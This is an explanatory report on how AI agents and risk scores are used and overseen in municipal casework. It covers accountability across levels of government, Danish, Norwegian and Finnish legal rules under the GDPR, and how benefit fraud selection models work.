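# Oversight of AI agents in municipal casework when several levels of government share responsibility

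## Who decides a municipal case, and what an AI agent changes

In municipal casework, a local authority handles one person's application, entitlement or obligation, from the application's arrival to the decision and follow-up. Cases include home care, help after an injury, unemployment programmes, building permits and free bus passes. A caseworker, the municipal employee in charge of the file, establishes the facts, applies the law and issues a decision, which is a binding ruling on the person's rights or duties that the person can normally appeal. Some decisions follow directly from a fact such as a date of birth. In others, the law gives the caseworker discretion to weigh the circumstances, so two careful caseworkers may reach different answers.

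Municipal offices mostly apply rules made elsewhere. The English bus pass is a small example. Hertfordshire County Council's *Bus pass for older people* lists three national acts, from 1985, 2000 and 2007, that oblige the council to run the scheme, and names Serco, a private contractor, as the firm that processes applicants' information. Telford and Wrekin Council's *Concessionary travel* requires residents with a disability to meet criteria from the Department for Transport, a national ministry. Councils can also add to the scheme. Worcestershire County Council's *Additional information about bus passes* describes a pass for a disabled traveller's companion as a "discretionary enhancement to the mandatory scheme". A free bus ride can therefore involve Parliament, a ministry, a council and a company, but an applicant who is wrongly refused sees only the council's letter.

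### Seven powers

Seven powers affect a case, and each can belong to a different body. A legislature makes the rule. A ministry or agency issues guidance on how to interpret it. This guidance seldom binds a court, but a busy caseworker will nearly always follow it. The money comes from a public budget. Agencies and companies supply the data and the software. An authority decides the case. A supervisor monitors how that authority works in general, and an appeal body reviews individual decisions.

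Paying and supplying are easy to overlook because neither looks like power over a case. In Denmark, a national taskforce for AI finances municipal trials. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, offers each cluster of municipalities up to 1.5 million kroner to test AI tools for building-permit caseworkers (KL, 2026). KL's May 2026 brochure on AI note-taking in employment services, *AI-understøttet dokumentation*, offers 750,000 kroner to a municipality that leads a group of others, if it contributes the same amount. Municipalities join voluntarily and still decide their own cases, but the grants influence which parts of casework change first.

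Software concentrates influence further. In *AI in Action*, an account of a conference session with speakers from KL and the British government, Pignataro (2026) reports that a single chatbot, Muni, serves 41 Danish municipalities. An estimate from the same session is that 99% of implementations use Microsoft or OpenAI platforms. The estimate came without a method, so the exact figure is unreliable, but if it is even roughly right, municipalities that think of themselves as deciding independently rely on much of the same software.

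### An invented case: the home adaptation

The resident, law and software in this example are fictional. A resident falls from a ladder and breaks her pelvis. Four months later she still cannot step over the edge of her bathtub, and she asks the municipality to replace it with a level shower and build a ramp at the front door. A national act entitles anyone with a lasting impairment to the changes necessary for living at home. Most of the possible disputes in her case are about whether her impairment is "lasting" and the changes are "necessary".

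National registers supply the resident's address, building details and hospital records. The municipality works in a shared system, which is software used by many municipalities. An AI agent in that system fetches the register data, reads the documents she attached, writes to her for anything missing, summarises the file and drafts a decision. A caseworker reads the draft, changes it or leaves it as is, then signs it. If the resident disagrees, she can appeal to a national board.

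| Power | Who holds it in the invented case | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | National parliament | That a lasting impairment gives a right to necessary changes |
| Issuing guidance | Ministry | How long "lasting" is, and what counts as proof |
| Paying | Municipality, with a partial refund from the state | How tight the budget for adaptations is |
| Supplying data | National register agencies | Which health and building records can reach the file |
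| Supplying software | A private company, under a joint municipal contract | What the agent looks up, asks for and drafts |
| Deciding | Municipality, through its caseworker | Whether she gets the shower and the ramp |
| Supervising | A national inspectorate, and an ombudsman for complaints | Whether the municipality's general practice is lawful |
| Hearing appeals | National appeal board | Whether this one decision stands |

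### Accountability, and the problem of many hands

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. For example, a municipality that publishes a description of its software, with nobody entitled to question it, has achieved transparency but not accountability.

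The home-adaptation case contains several such relationships. The caseworker answers to a manager. The municipality answers to the appeal board for this decision and to its elected council for its overall practice. The ministry answers to parliament. The software company answers to the municipalities that bought the product, on the terms of the contract, and owes the resident no explanation. An appeal is the only way she can get a binding answer on her own initiative. The board will ask the municipality why it refused the shower, but it has no power to ask the company why the agent looks in some registers and skips others.

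Suppose the municipality wrongly refuses the resident's application. The hospital's discharge letter, written two weeks after the fall, predicted full recovery. A later note from her physiotherapist did not, but it was in a register that the agent never queried. The company had built the search around hospital records because the ministry's guidance recommended them as proof. The municipality had raised the number of cases per caseworker when it bought the system, and the caseworker read a coherent draft and signed it. The ministry, the company, the municipality and the caseworker each have a reasonable excuse, but the resident still cannot wash herself.

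So many officials contribute to what a government does that it becomes hard, even in principle, to find the one who is morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He prefers to judge officials one by one, asking whether each contributed to the outcome and whether each can fairly plead ignorance or compulsion. He rejects putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have had no means of knowing, and blaming everybody equally, which treats an official who hid a fault like one who never heard of it.

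His test does identify responsible people in the shower case. If somebody at the company knew that the agent skipped a register and kept quiet, that person cannot plead ignorance. But both pleas are also easier to make when an AI agent is involved. The caseworker really did not know of the physiotherapist's note, because the software did the search. And a caseworker with ten minutes per draft can truthfully say that nobody gave her time to search for herself. One remedy is to decide in advance who has a duty to know what. Somebody at the company would have to know what the agent searches, and somebody at the municipality would have to know whether that search is good enough.

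The municipality issued the decision and is legally answerable for it, whoever made the mistake. For this resident, it largely doesn't matter who left the note out, because if she appeals and wins, she gets her shower. It matters more for everyone else, because other municipalities run the same agent with the same search, their residents may not appeal, and a ruling against one municipality does not oblige the company to change anything.

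### Fixed rules, risk scores and agents

A case goes through roughly the same steps everywhere. The authority receives the application, collects the facts, assesses them against the law, decides, notifies the person, and sometimes later checks that the conditions still hold. People use "AI" for software at any of these steps, which hides large differences in what the software takes over.

Fixed-rule automation is a program that applies conditions people have written out, so the same input always gives the same output. In the shower case, it could check that the resident lives at the address and that the form is complete, or calculate her share of the cost. Where the law leaves no discretion, it can take a case from application to decision without a caseworker. A mistake in the conditions repeats in every case it affects, but someone can find it by reading them.

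A risk score is a model's estimate, usually from patterns in earlier cases, of how likely a case is to contain error or fraud. Authorities use it to choose whom to investigate, so it takes over selection, either when the application comes in or in later checks. The score might be the reason the resident gets a visit from an inspector and a demand for two years of bank statements, while her neighbour with the same injury gets neither, though it would not refuse her the shower. A high score does not identify anything wrong in her file that she could rebut.

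An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal and chooses the next step itself. Fremfærd's *Fakta & cases* (2026), introductory material for Danish municipal staff, distinguishes an agent, which starts actions on its own, from an AI assistant, a chatbot that helps with one subject when someone asks. The Danish definition also requires an agent to work without human intervention, which is too strict for casework. The software in the shower case leaves the signature to a caseworker, but it is still an agent because it decides what to look up and what to ask.

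The AI agent takes over collecting information, handling correspondence, summarizing the case and writing the first draft. The formal division of responsibilities in the table above stays the same, but some discretion that the table doesn't list moves away from the caseworker. Before the agent, a caseworker who doubted a discharge letter could decide to call the physiotherapist. That choice was part of weighing the case, although no statute mentions it. With the agent, the choice depends on the model, the company's settings and whatever guidance the company followed. The caseworker can overrule a sentence in the draft that she disagrees with, but she has no such chance with a document that never reached the draft.

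Human caseworkers also miss documents when they are tired, new or covering for a colleague, while software can run the same search on every file. An agent can also keep a record of each query, which a caseworker working from memory does not have. Using an agent could therefore make a given task more or less reliable, and the result depends heavily on whether the caseworker sees the original documents or only the summary.

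Real products mix these functions. The Local Government Association's *Wigan Council* describes AI tools that the adult social care team in Wigan, in north-west England, developed with the company Agilisys Transform. The tools automate needs assessments, write up meetings and streamline case audits. This is close to the invented case, but it raises another worry. If the same tools help to prepare assessments and to audit them, they may miss the same problems both times.

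### How far use has come by late 2026

The best-documented English example is much simpler than the home adaptation. Worcestershire County Council, in the English Midlands, runs what it calls a bus pass AI agent. According to Lepone (2026), in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*, the tool checks the documents that applicants upload and flags wrong photographs, wrong dates of birth and unsuitable proofs of address. In its first eight months, the council used it to process almost 2,500 applications and check nearly 7,500 documents. The tool caught hundreds of problems that could have delayed a pass, so the council could resolve them earlier and residents had less need to get in touch again.

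Staff oversee each application before the final decision, so a person still grants or refuses the pass. Lepone does not say what this oversight involves. Staff might reopen all three documents or only the flagged ones, and these are very different safeguards. There is also no figure for how often the flags were wrong, so the published numbers are evidence of speed and convenience but provide little evidence of accuracy. The volume is somewhat reassuring, since roughly fifteen applications per working day is few enough for staff to check everything by hand if they chose to.

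It is also doubtful whether the tool is an agent in the sense used here, since checking a document and raising a flag does not require software to choose its own next step. The checks also concern the simple part of the work. Worcestershire County Council's *Disabled bus pass* lists people with an injury that "seriously impairs" their ability to walk among those eligible. Judging that is the same kind of casework as in the shower example, and none of the checks Lepone lists covers it.

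The council has set up some governance for its AI tools. Its AI strategy for 2025 to 2028 (Worcestershire County Council, 2026) records a published AI policy, a public web page on AI use, new AI questions in the privacy risk assessment form, and an internal audit of AI controls in progress. The uses it describes include Microsoft Copilot licences for 35 staff and a possible tool for finding errors in school attendance documents. The strategy does not mention the bus pass agent, perhaps because the council drafted the text before the agent's launch.

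Staffing may matter more than any of this. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported in November that the council was consulting on cutting 22 full-time-equivalent posts in children's and adult social care and using AI for the administrative work. Social workers would use Beam Notes, which turns meetings into structured reports and might free 20% to 30% of their time. The trade union Unison called the posts "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader, Adam Kent, replied that AI was a way to transform services, not to remove staff. The council faces a £98 million budget gap next year. Social care is a different service from bus passes, but human oversight takes working hours, and the council is looking for savings in the same budget that pays for them.

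Elsewhere in England, UKTN's *Lancashire Council signs £4.3m agentic AI deal* (2025) reports a contract with the software group Netcall that includes autonomous AI agents in the council's contact centre. The agents are meant to answer residents' queries, before most cases begin.

Denmark comes closer to a national count. KL keeps a public map of municipal AI projects, which opened in June 2024 with 94 projects and later reached 147, with six in ten in operation, according to DKNyt's *Flere projekter dukker op på kommunernes AI-landkort*. The latest count, which Pignataro published in January 2026, is 224 projects, 132 of them in operation, across 44 of Denmark's 98 municipalities. The share in operation is still about six in ten. A newer figure may follow. KL is updating the status of every project on the map and expects to survey all municipalities, according to its *Kommunernes digitaliseringsprogram*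 (2026), a status report on the first half of the year.

The map's total of 132 does not show how many municipalities let an agent prepare decisions. Municipalities enter their own projects, according to *Svar på spørgsmål fra Kirsten Normann Andersen (SF)* (2025), a reply from the Danish digital ministry (Digitaliseringsministeriet) to a member of parliament who had asked whether any overview existed. Projects that nobody enters are therefore missing. The map also includes chatbots, sensors that help prevent falls among elderly people, and a program for working out how many electric cars a municipality needs.

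The most relevant Danish tool is RoboRef, which listens to meetings between caseworker and resident and writes the minutes and the notes for the file. According to KL, employees in the municipality of Roskilde always check, complete and file the result. Several municipalities developed the tool with ATP, a public body that administers pensions and benefits, and the firm Droids Agency, so several organisations now have a part in producing even the minutes. KL argues that RoboRef strengthens residents' legal protection because the notes draw on the whole conversation. That is plausible, but KL's brochure is meant to recruit municipalities and contains no measurements. The use of AI beyond such tools has grown slowly, partly because Danish law has so far allowed AI that processes personal data only in employment services. Trials also often fail. In one programme that Pignataro mentions, six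 of 40 funded pilots reached implementation.

Most of this software writes, checks and answers, while people make the decisions. But mistakes in preparing a file can still lead to a wrong decision, as they did with the refusal in the shower case.

### What the national scandals can teach municipalities

Two scandals dominate discussion of automated welfare, and national bodies rather than municipalities ran both schemes. Australia's federal Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, which raised debts against benefit recipients based on averaged income data. The benefits office of the Dutch national Tax Administration wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. Neither scheme used an AI agent. Robodebt was mainly fixed-rule automation, and the Dutch office combined a risk score with very harsh repayment rules.

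Some of what went wrong could happen at any level of government. Software applies a false assumption to every case. Residents have trouble disproving a claim when the authority holds the data. Staff come to trust output they have no time to check. A shared municipal system can reproduce all of these problems across dozens of authorities at once.

The lines of responsibility do not carry over so well. In both countries the national government controlled most of the powers in the table and could end the practice on its own, as the Australian government eventually did. In a shared municipal system, there may be no single body that can do this. Each municipality is legally responsible for deciding its own cases, the ministry may have no authority over the contract, and the company may not know that a draft was unlawful. Municipalities also have caseworkers near enough to go and see the bathtub,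 which the national schemes mostly lacked. They keep that advantage only if caseworkers still make these visits once an agent is in use.

Denmark is a closer parallel for risk scoring, because a national body there selects benefit cases for checks and municipalities carry out many of the investigations.

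## Legal permission for a municipality to use AI

The agent in the shower case opens a hospital letter, searches registers and drafts a refusal. A caseworker may do all of that under the act that entitles the resident to home adaptations. Whether the municipality may use software for the same work is a separate legal question. Parliament, the ministries, the national data protection authority and the EU's court decide it, and the municipality has little say. In Denmark, for example, municipalities had state money for AI projects for several years but no clear permission to run them.

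The legal difficulties for a municipality that wants to use AI arise from data protection law rather than ordinary administrative law. Küçüksu and Olsen, two legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, explain in their forthcoming article *AI i den offentlige sektor* that the Danish Public Administration Act is neutral about technology, so an authority must establish the facts, hear the resident and give reasons whatever tools it uses. The Danish ombudsman has often criticised authorities over digital systems that broke these rules, but for how they had set the systems up rather than for the technology itself.

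### Article 6: a basis in national law

The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, requires a legal ground for processing personal data. Article 6 lists the grounds, and a public authority normally relies on one of two, either that the processing is necessary to meet a legal obligation or that it is necessary for a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority. The obligation or task must be based on EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and the exception that suits a public authority requires national law with specific safeguards for the person concerned.

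In the shower case, the municipality has a statutory task of deciding on home adaptations and needs the discharge letter to do so. The act that creates the task therefore also covers the caseworker who reads the letter. It is harder to say how much detail such an act must contain. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about the bulk collection of communications data, the EU court required legislation to lay down "clear and precise rules" on the scope of the measure, with minimum safeguards against abuse. It considered the safeguards all the more necessary when the processing is automated. Two years later the court extended this standard to routine administration by repeating the passage in a dispute over whether the Latvian tax authority could demand data from a website that carried car advertisements.

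Both judgments concern which data an authority obtains and for what purpose. Küçüksu and Olsen point out that the court has never ruled on the method of processing, or on AI that handles personal data before a person decides. So the court has left open whether using software to read the discharge letter requires a clearer statute than having a caseworker read it.

### Article 22: when a person signs but a score decides

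Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An authority may make such a decision only if a specific legal rule allows it. Refusing somebody a shower has legal effects. At first sight, though, Article 22 does not cover the shower case, because a caseworker made and signed the decision.

The EU court greatly weakened that defence in December 2023. SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders use its scores when they decide on credit. The court held that Article 22 can apply to the score itself if it plays a decisive part in the outcome, even though a person formally takes the decision afterwards. Küçüksu and Olsen consider the ruling relevant to public authorities as well, since the GDPR also binds them.

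Nobody yet knows when an agent's part in a decision becomes decisive. Suppose two municipalities use the same agent for home adaptations. In one, caseworkers open the medical documents, telephone the physiotherapist when in doubt and rewrite a third of the drafts. In the other, they sign nearly every draft within minutes. If the SCHUFA test depends on what happens in practice, only the second municipality has an Article 22 problem. A municipality could even make its own lawful system unlawful by giving each caseworker more cases. Suppliers cannot promise compliance on this point because they do not set the caseload.

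Küçüksu and Olsen expect the uncertainty to make authorities hesitant about even partial automation. The court has also held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation, which matters when a resident appeals.

### Asta and the Copenhagen model

Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, concluded in two opinions on the method of processing that municipalities needed a clearer legal basis than they had.

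Datatilsynet's opinion of May 2022 concerned Asta, a profiling tool from the company Schultz. Asta estimated the risk that a newly unemployed person claiming unemployment benefit would remain in contact with the municipal job centre for a long time. Datatilsynet concluded that municipalities could use it only with a basis in national law. It gave the example of the employment act, which authorised the minister to make rules for a national digital tool for job centres and unemployment funds. The minister had used that power to permit a tool much like Asta, but the permission covered only the one belonging to STAR, the state's labour market agency. Schultz withdrew Asta.

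The state and the municipalities wanted to estimate much the same thing about the same people, but only the state's software was lawful, so whoever wrote the legal permission in effect also chose the supplier. Küçüksu and Olsen find it unclear what kind of law would have satisfied Datatilsynet. The law might have to name the individual system or the type of AI, or it might be enough to allow AI support for a given task.

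Datatilsynet explained its reasons more fully in its opinion of November 2023. The municipality of Copenhagen wanted to develop, run and retrain a model that would identify residents who needed rehabilitation or training to maintain their physical abilities. It relied on two provisions of the Social Services Act, on training and on assistive devices. Datatilsynet replied that these provisions only oblige municipalities in general terms to perform certain tasks. Neither the text nor the preparatory works specifies how far a municipality may process personal data to perform them, or whether it may use such a model to do so. Datatilsynet therefore concluded that the provisions were not a sufficient basis for running the model.

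Much of the rest of the opinion explains why a general duty is enough for a caseworker but not for the model. Such models often process large amounts of data, some of it sensitive. They can find connections and draw conclusions far beyond what a caseworker could, so Datatilsynet considers casework with AI "fundamentally different" from the human casework that has been the norm. Residents cannot necessarily foresee that a model will assess their need for training. These residents were also vulnerable, because their health had already put them at risk of losing abilities.

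In January 2024 Datatilsynet accepted that Sønderborg municipality could publish an AI model together with the dataset behind it. It also advised authorities to consider a system's whole life cycle before developing it, including whether parliament would have to pass a rule before the system could go into operation.

### Is software more intrusive than a caseworker?

Küçüksu and Olsen accept that automated and human casework differ, but doubt that AI processing is always more intrusive. Their main objection is that Datatilsynet reasoned about AI in general instead of examining the system in front of it. The Copenhagen opinion does not set out which data the model would use, how it would process them or how the municipality would protect them from misuse. As far as Küçüksu and Olsen can see, Datatilsynet also did not find that the municipality would process irrelevant or unnecessary data.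 The refusal rested only on the method, and the opinion does not make clear which feature of the method was the problem.

They also argue from the text of the GDPR, which, like the Danish administrative act, is meant to be technology-neutral. If a municipality may lawfully use certain data to decide a case, requiring a second legal basis because AI does the processing seems to conflict with that neutrality. Danish statutes also rarely regulate how an authority reaches its decisions, since parliament leaves that to the general administrative act. Requiring explicit permission therefore means requiring something that Danish legislation seldom contains.

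Much depends on what the software does. The Copenhagen model would have predicted people's future needs, and Datatilsynet's point about foreseeability is convincing there. A resident who gives the municipality health information to get help with training can expect a therapist to read it, but is unlikely to expect it to be used for a statistical forecast. Parliament had not considered such forecasts when it wrote the two provisions. The same reasoning is much weaker for a program that puts three documents, which the caseworker must read anyway, into chronological order. That program processes the same data for the same decision, and the caseworker can check the result against the originals.

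An AI agent falls between these two. It reads the documents in the file, which looks harmless, but it also chooses which registers to query, and it can choose differently for each resident. In the shower case, that choice decided the outcome. An authority that assessed the individual system, as Küçüksu and Olsen want, would have good reason to be strict about the agent's search but relaxed about its summaries.

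Municipalities have also drawn broader conclusions than the two opinions require. Küçüksu and Olsen see signs that parts of the public administration now believe every AI system needs its own explicit statutory permission.

### What the uncertainty stopped

Between 2020 and 2022 the government, KL and the regions, which run the hospitals, launched 40 pilots to test AI in the public sector. Küçüksu and Olsen report the results of a 2024 evaluation of the programme by the consulting firm Deloitte. Six of the 22 completed pilots had gone into operation. Pignataro's figure of six in 40 probably counts the same six against all the pilots launched, including those still running at the time of the evaluation.

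Deloitte found that problems with data were the most frequent obstacle, followed by questions of legal interpretation and unclear legal basis. The pilots that did go into operation were generally legally simpler, used less sensitive data and seldom affected residents' rights directly. The legal requirement thus mostly held back the tools with the greatest influence over people's cases, where residents most need parliament to have considered the matter. A municipality could spend two years on such a tool before discovering the legal obstacle.

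Clearer law would not have saved all 16. Küçüksu and Olsen describe several Danish systems that had other faults. A system the municipality of Horsens used to check for social fraud made too many errors. A tool meant to speed up decisions about who should get help with cleaning had too little data. PLAI, which proposed visiting schedules for home care, could count working hours and the number of different carers sent to one person, but had no data on how well a carer and an elderly resident got on.

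The two opinions also affected systems that Datatilsynet had never examined. Several municipalities feared breaking the law and shut down their systems altogether, regardless of what the systems did. A legal review in the files of Københavns Kommune, the municipality of Copenhagen, found no legal basis in the Social Services Act or elsewhere for training, running or retraining a system it calls "algorithm 1". Other municipalities interpreted the same rules differently. The municipalities in one rehabilitation pilot reached different conclusions about whether the project was legal, so a resident's exposure to AI could depend on how cautious the local lawyers were.

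Some public authorities used AI unlawfully despite the legal uncertainty. When Datatilsynet surveyed public authorities in 2023, a number had relied on a legal basis that it considered unsuitable, and some could not name one. An authority that cannot say why its processing is lawful has probably not thought much about who is responsible for the result.

### Permission for one field at a time

The Danish state first responded by writing a separate legal permission for each use of AI. In its 2024–2025 session, parliament considered a bill that would let a minister make rules for AI in decisions about extra grants for disabled students. In June 2025 the employment ministry issued an order that allows the Working Environment Authority, the state workplace inspectorate, to use AI in its inspections. Both examples concern national agencies, each of which belongs to one ministry whose minister can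 sponsor the rule it needs. A municipality works under the laws of many ministries and has to wait for each one to make the rules it needs.

Municipalities got their first permission of this kind in employment services. The process was fast. KL received the draft order on 10 December 2025 and had until 5 January to comment (KL, 2026). Beskæftigelsesministeriet issued the final version, *Bekendtgørelse om kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger med kunstig intelligens* (2026), on 20 January, and municipalities could use it from 1 February.

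KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation for municipal staff, explains that the order covers the employment act and work-related tasks under the laws on social assistance, sick pay, integration and support for disabled people in work. Municipalities may use AI to summarise cases, write notes, profile residents and recommend measures, and they may train models on residents' data. According to Københavns Kommune (2026), they may develop, test or buy the tools. KL describes the purpose as giving each municipality freedom to choose the best solution. The order reverses the result of the Asta case, which arose in the same field.

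The order does not permit decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and KL adds that a human caseworker must always be involved. After SCHUFA, that wording does not settle the hardest cases, in which a caseworker takes part in the decision but the software still plays the decisive role. Municipalities must also tell residents that they use AI, and KL suggests they can do this by referring to a privacy policy that describes it. A resident would then learn that software had profiled her only by reading the policy, which few people are likely to do.

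The state changed its own supervision of job centres on the same day, 1 February 2026. Until then it had monitored whether people who had been unemployed for more than a year got at least one active measure and four meetings annually. It has dropped those requirements and plans to follow up on results from January 2027, such as how many people find work or education and how satisfied they are. These results can show that a job centre performs badly overall, but they would be unlikely to reveal that a profile had steered one group of residents towards the wrong help.

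According to Københavns Kommune's *AI i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, employment is the first and so far only welfare area with a legal basis for AI in both casework and services that residents use directly. Copenhagen's employment administration has asked for 3.2 million kroner a year from 2027 to 2030 for AI in this area.

If the resident in the shower case lived in Denmark, the municipality could therefore use AI to summarise her file when she applied for sick pay. It would have no comparable permission when she applied for the shower, even if both cases contained the same discharge letter. Küçüksu and Olsen call this an asymmetry between legal bases and consider it the main weakness of legislating sector by sector. It is especially awkward for a shared system meant for use across departments. Eldercare may also get its own rule, since Ældreministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*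 would let the minister for elderly people make rules on AI in that sector.

### One general act, drafted twice

Küçüksu and Olsen prefer a framework act, which would regulate AI across the whole public sector and let ministers add detailed rules for their own fields. The government moved in that direction on 12 February 2026, when it published a draft act on AI and personal data in public administration for consultation.

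Danske Regioner (2026), the association of the regions, summarised the draft for its board. The draft would give authorities one general legal basis for developing AI systems and using them for decision support. It defined decision support as a suggestion or recommendation from an AI system that a person includes in an overall professional assessment, without the system making the decision. It gave no permission for automated decisions. Instead, the government, KL and the regions planned to agree on a study of where automated decisions might be suitable and where authorities should avoid them.

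The draft would not have changed residents' rights to appeal, see their file and comment on the facts, and municipalities would still have had to comply with the GDPR, administrative law and the law of each sector. But it would have shifted much of the responsibility to the municipality. Without a general legal basis, somebody at national level has to approve each kind of use. The draft would have left the municipality to judge whether a system is necessary and proportionate, and whether its caseworkers really decide. If it judged wrongly, it could no longer have blamed a gap in the law.

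Danske Regioner supported the draft, although it believes data protection law already permits AI for decision support. It wanted the draft to state more clearly that the permission also covers work that involves no decisions about individuals, such as quality control and planning.

DSAM's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), the reply from the general practitioners' professional society, is more critical. DSAM accepts the need for a general basis and sees considerable benefits for the health service. Its main concern is how much the draft left to ministers. A minister could have decided by order which safeguards applied to sensitive data and made exceptions to residents' rights, including the rights to see their data and have it deleted. According to Danske Regioner, the drafters considered such exceptions necessary because of the demands on authorities'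 resources and because the way AI systems work can make the rights hard to honour. DSAM objected that the GDPR requires a legislative measure for such restrictions, and that orders do not receive the same parliamentary scrutiny as acts. HK Kommunal, a union for municipal staff, had made a similar complaint about ministerial powers in employment legislation, arguing that they shift power from parliament to the government.

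DSAM also doubted that the line between supporting a decision and making one would hold in practice. The draft's explanatory notes acknowledged that staff might give a system's assessment more weight than their professional judgment, and that the boundary with automated decisions was still unsettled. DSAM asked for rules on the working conditions staff need to make a real assessment themselves, and for the system to log automatically which data it had used, what it had produced and which version of the model was running. Without the version number, nobody could later establish whether a mistake came from the model, the data or the way staff used the system.

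The draft bill had already lapsed when DSAM replied to the consultation on 2 March. The prime minister had called an election 12 days after the consultation opened, which cancelled all pending legislation, according to Computerworld's *Længe ventet lovforslag klar* (2026). Municipalities waited almost seven months for the next version.

The new Danish draft bill came out on 14 September, with comments due by 12 October, according to the consultation notice from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digitisation agency, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). It again proposes a general legal basis for public authorities and bodies to develop and use AI systems when they process personal data as part of their tasks. Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, said it would study what had changed since February, according to Telecompaper's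 *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*. At the end of October the Danish press still described the act as forthcoming.

Human control remains the main point of dispute. In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of the firm Mimer Cybersecurity, calls the new draft dangerous and warns that it invites unlawful practice because its requirements for human control are not clear enough. Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, vice-chair of the Danish social workers' union, sees opportunities for AI to help with anything from paperwork to suggesting the next step in a case. In Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026), she also warns about what it will demand of caseworkers' time, skills and professional judgment.

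Their concern is well founded whatever the final wording. A general permission removes the obstacle that has kept most municipal AI out of sensitive cases, and defining decision support does not give caseworkers time to disagree with a draft. The EU AI Act will add duties for authorities that use high-risk systems, but the permission could take effect before supervision is in place. The European Parliament voted to postpone important parts of the Act, as Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reported in June, and Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

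### Norway and Finland

Norway and Finland apply the same GDPR as Denmark, but their legislation has concentrated on Article 22 and software that decides alone, while Danish debate has centred on Article 6 and software that assists a caseworker. Norway and Finland put their rules into general acts on administrative procedure, which bind municipal offices as well as state agencies, so their municipalities do not have to wait for ministries to act one at a time.

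Section 11 of the Norwegian justice ministry's April 2025 bill for a new administration act lets an authority automate casework, including decisions, as long as it meets the ordinary requirements for casework. The authority may not automate a decision if the law that decision is based on rules it out, and a decision that falls under Article 22 of the GDPR needs a special legal basis. The government can provide that basis by regulation for a whole field, after assessing how intrusive the decisions are and whether the field's rules suit automation. The ministry presented the section as a statement of existing law.

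Küçüksu and Olsen read section 11 as a sufficient basis for AI in casework, provided that more intrusive decisions rest on clearer law. Datatilsynet's reasoning could be used to argue against that reading. Section 11 avoids the term "artificial intelligence" to stay neutral about technology, so it is no more specific about a particular model than the Danish provisions on training and assistive devices were. It does show that the legislature has considered automation as such, which the Danish provisions do not.

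Finland is stricter about software that makes decisions. Section 53 e of its Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only in simple cases that require no discretion. The software must follow fixed rules, so that the authority can trace how the conditions in the law led to the result. Machine learning may only support a human decision. Authorities must adopt written rules for how the system handles cases and keep documentation to show that it is lawful. A human caseworker must sign the documents behind the decision and record the steps taken to check its quality. Legal responsibility stays with the authority that introduced the system. Under these rules, an official would find it hard to argue that nobody had a duty to know how the software worked.

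These controls would not help the resident who needs a shower. Her entitlement is a matter of judgment, so a Finnish municipality could not automate the decision. But it could let an AI agent search the registers and draft the refusal for a caseworker to sign, and Finnish law on automation does not regulate that kind of support.

| Rule | AI that prepares a decision for a caseworker | Software that takes the decision | Reach |
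|---|---|---|---|
| Danish employment order, in use since February 2026 | Allowed, including profiling | Not allowed | Municipal employment services only |
| Danish general draft of February 2026, lapsed | Allowed in all fields | Not allowed | Public administration, including municipalities |
| Norwegian bill of April 2025 | Allowed if the ordinary rules for casework hold | Allowed, with a special legal basis under Article 22 | State and municipal authorities |
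| Finnish Administrative Procedure Act | Not regulated | Allowed without discretion, with fixed rules only | State and municipal authorities |

The Danish drafts cover the software that municipalities are most likely to buy. Finland has the strictest procedural controls, but they apply to software that an agent would seldom replace. Denmark could apply similar controls to the software its drafts cover. Küçüksu and Olsen suggest that Denmark learn from the Finnish procedures, and the GDPR does not limit written handling rules and a named official to decisions made without a caseworker.

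## National risk scores and the local investigations they trigger

No benefits office can investigate everyone it pays, and several welfare states now use risk scores to choose which cases to examine closely. Often a national body calculates the score and a different office, in many cases a municipal one, writes to the resident.

### How a selection model works

Developers build a selection model from cases that officials have already checked. Each case has a label, usually "correct" or "incorrect", and a set of facts that the office knew before the check, such as income, household size and type of tenancy. A program works out which facts turned up more often in the incorrect cases and gives each fact a weight. For a new case, it adds up the weights into a score. The office ranks its cases by score, sets a threshold and investigates everyone above it.

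Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to 10,000 households and 1,000 of them receive the wrong amount. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Whom the city investigates | Wrong payments found | Households investigated for nothing | Wrong payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 households at random | 50 | 450 | 950 |
| The 500 highest scores | 200 | 300 | 800 |
| The 2,000 highest scores | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |

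The model finds four times as many wrong payments as a random check of the same size, but 300 of the 500 households it selects receive exactly what they should. If the city lowers the threshold, it catches more wrong payments but investigates five times as many correctly paid households. How many of them to investigate for each wrong payment found is a political question, although in practice the number often depends on how many investigators are available.

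The labels in the training data matter as much as the threshold for an investigation. Officials usually check some groups more closely than others. If they have mostly checked single parents, the files contain many faults by single parents, and the model may give single parents extra points. Staff then investigate more single parents, find more faults and add them to the training data. The label "incorrect" may also cover both a forged contract and a forgotten signature. A model trained on that label predicts mistakes as well as fraud, so its score does not show whether an applicant lied. People with irregular work or complicated households make more mistakes because they have to provide more information.

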